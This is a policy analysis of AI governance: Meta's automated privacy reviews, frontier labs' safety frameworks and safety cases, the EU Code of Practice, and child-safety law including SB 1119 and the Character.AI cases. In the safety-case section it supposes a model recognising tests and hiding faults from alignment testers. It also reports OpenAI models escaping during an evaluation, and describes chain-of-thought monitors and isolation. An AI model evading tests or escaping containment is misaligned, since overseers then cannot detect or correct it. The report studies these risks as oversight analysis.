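In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. According to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), most of them were held by staff who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, and Protti told employees that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable". Meta's *Privacy Progress* reports that more than 3,000 people work mainly on privacy, so the cut was small overall, but it fell heavily on reviewers.

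AI may not have been the main reason for the cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. Meta had built its privacy programme in a hurry after 2019, and could plausibly need fewer people once it was running. The article also notes that the affected teams seem to be those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement.

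Meta made larger cuts in May 2026, laying off about a tenth of its staff (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation*, 2026). Gergely reports in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* that some teams lost 30 to 40 percent of their people. He connects the upheaval with a series of failures, including one that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the owner's email address. He does not blame automated risk reviews for that failure.

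### A worked example: software against human reviewers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company makes 10,000 product changes a year, and 500 of them contain a serious problem. Human reviewers catch 80 percent of the problems in the changes they examine, but they have time for only 3,000 changes. Software examines all 10,000 and catches 40 percent of the problems.

If the reviewers choose changes at random, they see 150 of the problems and catch 120. The software is half as accurate but catches 200. It catches more than they do whenever its accuracy exceeds their accuracy multiplied by the share of problems they see. Here that product is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent.

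Good reviewers don't choose at random. If the 3,000 riskiest-looking changes contain 400 of the problems, people catch 320, and the software would need an accuracy of 64 percent to match them. The company could also combine the two:

| Who reviews what | Caught by people | Caught by software | Total out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review 3,000 random changes | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Software reviews everything | 0 | 200 | 200 |
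| People review the riskiest 3,000 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| People review the riskiest 1,000, which contain 250 problems; software reviews the rest | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| People review 1,000 badly chosen changes, which contain 100 problems; software reviews the rest | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| People review the riskiest 3,000; software reviews the rest | 320 | 40 | 360 |

Meta's plan to automate 90 percent of reviews resembles the two combinations in which people review 1,000 changes. The company catches almost as many problems as before with a third of the human work if those changes are chosen well, but far fewer if they are chosen badly, so it matters a great deal who decides which projects people see. The company does best if it adds software and keeps all its reviewers.

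Releasing changes faster can cancel the gain from automating reviews, which is what worried the former executive. If automation let the company release twice as many changes, and people and software each doubled their reviews but still caught 60 percent of the problems, they would miss 400 a year instead of 200.

Meta's old process differed from the example because the FTC order does not let the company skip a privacy review, so its reviewers would have had to spread their time over all 10,000 changes. If these hurried reviews caught 35 percent of the problems, the reviewers would find 175, fewer than the software would. This makes the case for automation stronger at Meta than the table suggests, unless the company is willing to hire more reviewers or launch more slowly.

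The totals also count every problem equally, although one flaw that exposes children to strangers may matter more than 50 confusing consent forms. Software that catches most of the confusing forms may still miss the flaw.

Meta already audits automated decisions, so it could replace these invented figures with real ones. Suppose people rechecked a random 500 of 9,000 automated approvals and found serious problems in 10. The best estimate would be 180 bad approvals in total, with a plausible range of about 100 to 330. The true number would probably be somewhat higher, because the auditors would miss some problems too.

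### Can AI carry out an impact assessment?

Other companies are also automating their reviews or want to. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) lists Amazon and Meta among the companies keen to replace or supplement privacy staff with AI. It also describes DataGrail, a firm whose software writes a privacy impact assessment for a person to approve. Microsoft automates part of its process for generative AI products.

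AI is well suited to part of the job. Hundreds of data protection laws apply around the world, and no reviewer can remember them all. Software can also apply the same standard to every project. Ben Brook, whose company Transcend sells such tools, told Bloomberg Government that a well-built system can match or outperform people in privacy reviews, while a poor one "will just produce garbage". He has a commercial interest in claiming that AI can match people, but the claim is plausible for routine legal checks.

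It is less plausible for harms that depend on how people will use a product. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess such risks, which require expertise from several disciplines. That may be too strong as a general claim, since experiments have found that AI can help people think of more harms. But people still judged the suggestions in those experiments, whereas nobody has a duty to disagree when a system issues the decision.

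Automated reviews can also spread a mistake further than a human reviewer would, because a bad rule approves every product with the same fault until someone notices. Instant answers also make the system easier to manipulate. A team that gets an inconvenient requirement could reword its questionnaire answers and try again, which would be slower and more embarrassing with a human reviewer. Meta could discourage this by keeping every version of the answers and sending repeated attempts to a person.

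Stacey Brandenburg, a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the company that signed a settlement, not its software vendor, would probably be responsible for the duties in it. There is little precedent for how regulators will treat automated reviews under such settlements.

### The FTC and the Muse investigation

The FTC was trying to tighten Meta's settlement before the automation began. In 2023 it proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the independent assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme had no material gaps. Among other failures, the FTC cited coding errors in Messenger Kids (an app for children under 13) that let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Those errors date from 2017 to 2019, so they are not evidence against automated reviews.

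*FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) objected that the proposal would give the assessor control over every launch. In its formal response, Meta (2024) argued that the FTC could not change the order without its consent, and that gaps in a privacy programme do not make it ineffective. The second point is fair, because any review system misses some problems. Even the best arrangement in the worked example misses 140. In November 2026, Meta's lawyer told a judge that only the court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

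The existing order may still produce an independent check, because the assessor must examine the privacy programme every two years and cannot rely mainly on managers' assurances. Under the order's timetable, the current assessment period began around spring 2025, just as Meta introduced the automation, and ends around spring 2027. The assessor's report will go to the FTC, which may or may not publish it.

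A more urgent test is Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026 and that people have downloaded more than 10 million times. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that employees complained in internal posts that Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs. One employee had never discussed banking with it. Muse reminded another to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

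The default permission was a choice that any reviewer, human or automated, could have questioned before launch. The problem with the bank balances might have appeared only in testing or use. Muse may have mixed up users' accounts, or it may have invented the figures, as it did with some information about purchases. Reuters does not attribute either problem to automated reviews.

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation of Meta's Muse AI agent by several states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Meta has a strong financial reason to avoid another privacy scandal. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge ruled in October that the company must pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices.

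Muse was a completely new product, so it should have needed the longer written report under the FTC order. That report should show whether Meta knew about the notification permission before launch, which safeguards it considered, and why it rejected any of them.

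## Safety frameworks and safety cases at frontier laboratories

Microsoft and Meta mostly review products one at a time. The companies that build the strongest models also need rules for the model itself, because thousands of products may depend on it and some of its dangers appear before anyone outside the company uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set out these rules in a safety framework.

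### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, covers four dangers. A model might help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It might replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. It might sabotage a company or government that relies on it. It might also automate research, especially AI research, so fast that the other dangers develop very quickly.

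For each danger, Anthropic lists its own plans next to stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but commits only to its own plans. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether development and release can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

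OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A committee of the board can reverse the decision.

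The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also discusses possible ways to detect models that could undermine human control. Early-warning tests are supposed to alert staff before a model reaches one of these levels. Once it does, internal councils review the company's response.

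All three frameworks cover AI that speeds up AI research, but they set the threshold in different places:

| | Threshold for AI research | What must happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, or models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost | Anthropic carries out its plans for security, monitoring and alignment testing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
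| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Adequate safeguards during development | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates; at a higher level, models can do all the work of any AI research team | Stronger security; a safety case before launch or large-scale internal use | Internal councils |

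If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic could have crossed its threshold while OpenAI was still well short of its Critical threshold. OpenAI's High threshold is lower, roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Still, the companies disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous.

### How a safety case works

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long safety case about misaligned models. It has four parts:

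1. **Claim.** The risk that Anthropic's models will cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own is low.
2. **Argument.** Anthropic supports this with eight smaller claims. For example, it argues that a severe fault running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if one had.
3. **Evidence.** To support the claim about unnoticed faults, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training methods, a review of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests.
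4. **Challenge.** Readers look for ways the argument could fail. Anthropic suggests several itself, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

That last possibility is serious because one mistake could undermine several claims. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards would miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of harm is 0.8 percent. But a model that recognises tests could hide the fault from the alignment testers and behave well whenever staff check the safeguards. If the safeguards always fail in those cases, the chance of harm rises to 2 percent.

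Outside reviewers can look for such connections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this safety case on METR's behalf, using the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they saw only the report, not the data behind it.

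The safety cases that OpenAI now writes before major training runs are meant to cover what happens during development. According to Constantin, Altman said in September 2026 that older frameworks, including OpenAI's own, did not cover this and focused mainly on releasing finished models. Because there is no model to test before training, the evidence has to come from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and the security of the computers it will run on. This evidence cannot establish that the new model will be safe, only whether the company is ready to contain it and which warning signs would stop the run. If only OpenAI's staff read these cases, the cases will be challenged less than Anthropic's were.

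### OpenAI's checks on Astra

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This gave OpenAI a reason to consider risks that arise before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

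OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments and limited network access. It also introduced automated monitors that read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and alert security staff, who can interrupt dangerous activity. The framework worked fairly well because OpenAI acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. The pause was limited, though, because work that met the new rules could continue.

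OpenAI also made an alignment evaluation, which Lehane calls a "gate", mandatory before broader internal use of Astra. This is a sensible place for a check, since staff may use a model for months before its release, including to build its successor. But Lehane describes the gate in one sentence and does not give the pass mark or say who could grant an exception. The gate would also come too late to prevent an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, so isolation and monitoring have to cover that stage.

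### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to apply. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled.

Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, the total gain is ninefold. At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must observe or expect this pace, measured against the fastest progress it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

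In its August report, Anthropic told the public that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to two.

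METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low. It also finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July 15, the date the report covers, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public report therefore probably understated how close the company was to the threshold, but did not conceal a clear crossing.

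METR published a broader study the same day, November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, measurement alone cannot establish whether progress has passed a threshold of exactly two. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

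Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She also estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working:

- Overall progress comes from more computing power and from using it more efficiently. Researchers improve only the efficiency, so it must grow perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
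- Finding these improvements takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
- Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

This rough calculation is close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic staff informally report. If it is right, a threshold of doubled progress gives a very late warning, because researchers would already be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

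*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares, in which the company changed its public position. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it admitted that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

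### What the policy required next

Anthropic did not have to stop anything. Under the policy, it plans to:

- carry out ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test its models' alignment systematically, including by trying to fool its own testing methods;
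- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on this work and have at least one independent expert review the reports.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that its own chief executive could not do so by misusing them. Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard alone. In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

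The policy's strictest duties concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must get a full external review. Anthropic must also delay development if it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

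But the November decision concerned the company's overall pace, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model. Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models is also hard to get, so the duty to delay may never apply. Anthropic later postponed a training run and paused new releases, but the policy allows such steps without clearly requiring them in this situation.

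### What the companies dropped, and why

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

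Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments, but he accepted that people could easily have thought the old policy was binding. The company's freedom to revise the policy makes the change less of a breach, but it also means that the original commitment was weaker than it looked.

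In exchange, Anthropic added the risk reports and public safety goals, which have produced useful disclosures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. It is worrying that a safeguard could fail for so long, though the public might never have heard about it without the reports.

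Anthropic has also made smaller changes:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular testing every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests; the latest had finished three days late |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main danger was many people using a jailbroken model, not a few people stealing it |
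| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and approves the reviewers | Stronger outside accountability |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The company was growing and some information was very sensitive |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied that security standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reason for the change was plausible, but relaxing a standard just before having to meet it will naturally attract suspicion.

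OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it decided the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the Critical threshold in the previous framework described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for covering misalignment during internal use, but objects that it does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

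Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by the third version of its safety framework. That version also extended safety case reviews to some internal uses.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules have since led OpenAI to include manipulation in its published commitments again. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks from the most powerful models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California law. The framework covers all four risks.

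Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act's duties on severe risks are binding either way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories must:

- write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, review it at least once a year, and explain any changes;
- decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and hold back, restrict or withdraw a model that exceeds it;
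- give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before the model goes on the market;
- use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available;
- protect model weights and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines.

The Commission has access to evidence and can fine a company that breaks the underlying law up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But each company proposes its own risk tiers and decides what it considers acceptable. The AI Office can question a weak threshold only if it knows enough about the model to recognise one.

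### Can a company bind itself?

A voluntary safety framework lacks the outside enforcement that usually makes a promise binding. The company sets the threshold, measures its own progress and can change the rules.

Anthropic clarified its definition of doubled progress in April 2026 and revised the threshold again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The reasoning is sound, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the change took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was an honest correction or one made for convenience.

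Measurement has been a problem too. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and later that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting these reviews before it had to. Its policy requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or after the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, and that conclusion is the judgement that most needs checking.

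The internal checks are weaker than they look. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he adds that the trust had the power to request an external review of the August report and had not used it. The S-1 presents AI that improves AI as central to Anthropic's business, so the company has a strong commercial reason to keep going when it approaches this threshold.

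Some evidence suggests that frameworks still influence companies. OpenAI interrupted work on a valuable model because of a threshold it had written itself. While trying to sell shares, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met an alarming threshold. However, misleading investors in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Fear of legal liability may have mattered as much as the safety policy.

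Companies seem better at keeping promises to publish information than promises to pause. Publishing a report costs little and a missing one is obvious, whereas a pause could cost billions and the company can usually find a reason why the conditions for it do not apply. California's law makes it illegal to lie about following a framework, but it does not stop a company from weakening the framework first. Anthropic could partly address this without waiting for a new law by letting an outside evaluator decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and by not changing the threshold's definition until that evaluator has published an opinion on the change.

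## Safety by design for children: chatbots and image generators

Frontier safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, but a system far too weak to help anyone build a weapon can still harm a child. Several families have sued over such harm. Before those lawsuits, a group of AI companies had promised to build child protection into their products, though the promise mainly covered sexual abuse.

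### The 2024 Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, nine companies agreed to principles meant to stop people from using generative AI to create child sexual abuse material or sexually harm children in other ways. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, organised the agreement with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) lists the signers as Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. The list that Thorn (2025) published the following March also included Amazon and Invoke, but not xAI.

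The principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance. In Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the first promise is to build and train models that "proactively address child safety risks". The companies also promised to report on their progress. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an update from October of that year, describes both what companies had done and where their protections fell short:

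| Stage | Expected work | Weaknesses after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove abuse material from training data | Ordinary filters for adult content miss some of it |
| Release | Assess models before releasing or hosting them; label their output as AI-generated | Hosting sites do not check uploads consistently; almost no open-source releases support labelling |
| Maintenance | Block abusive requests, report abuse material and remove dangerous models | Companies have no meaningful safeguards against the use of AI agents to automate sexual extortion |

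A model trained on data free of abuse material may still be able to produce it by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult sexual content. Developers therefore need to test the finished model, but the law restricts who may handle abuse material, so they cannot freely check what a model would produce. Thorn wants governments and companies to set up partnerships that would let testers do this lawfully.

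### Civitai's missing checks

Civitai, one of the original signers, runs a website where people share AI models, including image generators. In July 2024, Thorn reported that Civitai still needed to assess new models before hosting them and review those it already hosted. In October, Civitai reported no further progress and cited other priorities. By January 2025 it had removed 183 models optimised for producing abuse material and banned 17,436 accounts, but it still had not introduced the assessments.

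This was a failure of design as well as moderation. Civitai had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload such models by October 2024. But removing a model after publication does not recover the copies people have already downloaded. Thorn listed the assessments among the steps Civitai needed to take to meet its commitments, and the agreement had no penalty for missing them.

The published totals do not show how many prompts the filters missed. Civitai said it had detected over 252,000 prompts that broke its rules. If its filter caught 99 percent of such prompts, it missed about 2,500. If it caught 80 percent, it missed about 63,000. A rising total could also mean either a better filter or more abuse.

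Thorn did not verify the companies' figures. It also sells software for detecting abuse material, so it has a commercial interest in recommending specialised detection tools, although its warning about ordinary filters is plausible. Even so, its reports are more useful than a list of signers because they name companies and list the same unfinished tasks in successive reports.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

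Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, lets people create AI characters and talk to them. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the characters acted as young users' friends, therapists and romantic partners. Harrison Dupré adds in a later article that the founders had said openly that users should decide what the service was for. Microsoft's impact assessment, by contrast, requires a team to list a product's intended and unsupported uses before building it.

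In late 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. She alleged that the platform had sexually and emotionally abused her son and that this led to his death. Several other families then sued. The company settled the cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount and without a verdict, so the families' claims about what caused the harm remain allegations.

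Such cases raise the question of whether a chatbot can have a design defect. In product liability law, a design defect is a fault in a product's plan, such as a badly placed fuel tank in a car, rather than a mistake in making a single unit, such as a loose bolt. For a chatbot, the alleged defect might be a decision to allow romantic role-play without checking users' ages. The idea suits AI products because one design choice can affect millions of conversations. Causation is harder to establish, since a chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user writes, and a death by suicide usually has more than one cause.

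Character.AI made its largest design change after the first lawsuit. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company called this step more conservative than its competitors' approach. In 2026 it announced more support for users who mention self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations. The order of events suggests that legal pressure mattered, though lawmakers and parents were also criticising the company. The 2025 restriction also shows that such a limit was technically possible, which makes it harder to explain why the company had not introduced it earlier.

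### Minors' chats in the bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. It went bankrupt partly because lawsuits left it with large legal bills and partly because it earned too little to cover the cost of running its chatbots.

Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI then proposed to sell data from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included private chats, location-related information and the risk scores the company had assigned to some users. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million, and the proposed contract did not restrict how it could use or resell the data.

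A sale contract that Character.AI circulated in early November omitted all nine conditions the states had requested to protect user data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, had asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, but the judge only encouraged the company to consider one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The company argued that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. Later in November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations from the sale.

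The states won much of that minimum. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

The exclusion may not protect everyone who used the service as a child. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 and is now 19 no longer has an under-18 account, and a child who gave a false age may never have had one. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors, which is a better test because a conversation is still sensitive after the user turns 18. The company did not say in its announcement what will happen to the excluded data.

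### How OpenAI came to support SB 1119

California's main response to these harms, SB 1119, is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. State Senator Steve Padilla, who co-authored the bill, said Raine died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Padilla's statement is not a court finding about the cause of death.

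KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists and other industry groups fought a similar bill in 2025, which the child advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored and Governor Newsom vetoed that October. Common Sense Media then proposed putting the issue to voters. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI responded in December with a competing ballot measure that largely repeated a different bill, which Newsom had signed in October. The two organisations merged their proposals in January 2026 but later paused the joint measure to pursue legislation instead. SB 1119 and a parallel bill built on that joint proposal, according to the California State Assembly.

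OpenAI (2026) did not publicly support SB 1119 until August 28, when it wrote to Newsom three days before the Assembly passed the bill. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 in May, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records further amendments on August 17 and 28. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak to the governor that week, and that the last amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the changes.

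Legislative digests published by CalMatters show how the bill became weaker:

| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | A chatbot must not pose an unreasonable risk of the listed harms to a minor | No such duty |
| Audit reports | The attorney general receives every report | The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause |
| Family lawsuits | Punitive damages available | Actual damages and legal fees; no mention of punitive damages |

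Newsom signed the bill on September 10, a day after Lehane endorsed it. Lehane attributed some of OpenAI's new endorsements to the recent jump in AI capabilities, but public pressure and the chance to influence the final text are more likely reasons for this one. The alleged harms to children involved much older models, and OpenAI had already backed the joint ballot measure in January. OpenAI did accept real duties, including audits, as well as the risk of lawsuits from families.

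### What SB 1119 requires

Most of the law's duties begin on July 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must complete a risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children may use. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The company must explain how it tested for each and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. It must also:

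- determine users' ages, or give everyone the protections meant for children;
- limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, with only a parent able to change the limits;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging emotional reliance;
- respond to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by notifying a linked parent, where this is safe, or by giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

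OpenAI had already built some of this. On August 18, ten days before its letter to Newsom, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. It has break reminders and stronger content protections, and OpenAI also offers parental controls. The company's rules prohibit the chatbot from engaging romantically with these users or encouraging emotional dependence. The launch came the year after Raine's death and while the legislature was finishing the bill, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI would have acted without outside pressure.

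The time limits may also interrupt useful work. OpenAI told Newsom that almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's teenage users rely on it each week to study, look things up, practise skills or get work done. A 17-year-old with a long assignment could reach the two-hour limit and would then need a parent with a linked account to raise it.

Companies have until 2029 to complete their first independent audit, then need another every two years. They also need one before releasing a major change that their own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. According to the California State Assembly, the American Innovators Network complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, and this exemption addresses that complaint. But it would probably have exempted Character.AI, which never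 covered its costs and whose platform sold for about $32 million. A small company can have millions of young users, so the number of children using a chatbot would be a better threshold than revenue.

The fines could be much larger than those under SB 53. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children could owe $50 million.

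### Promises before release and liability after harm

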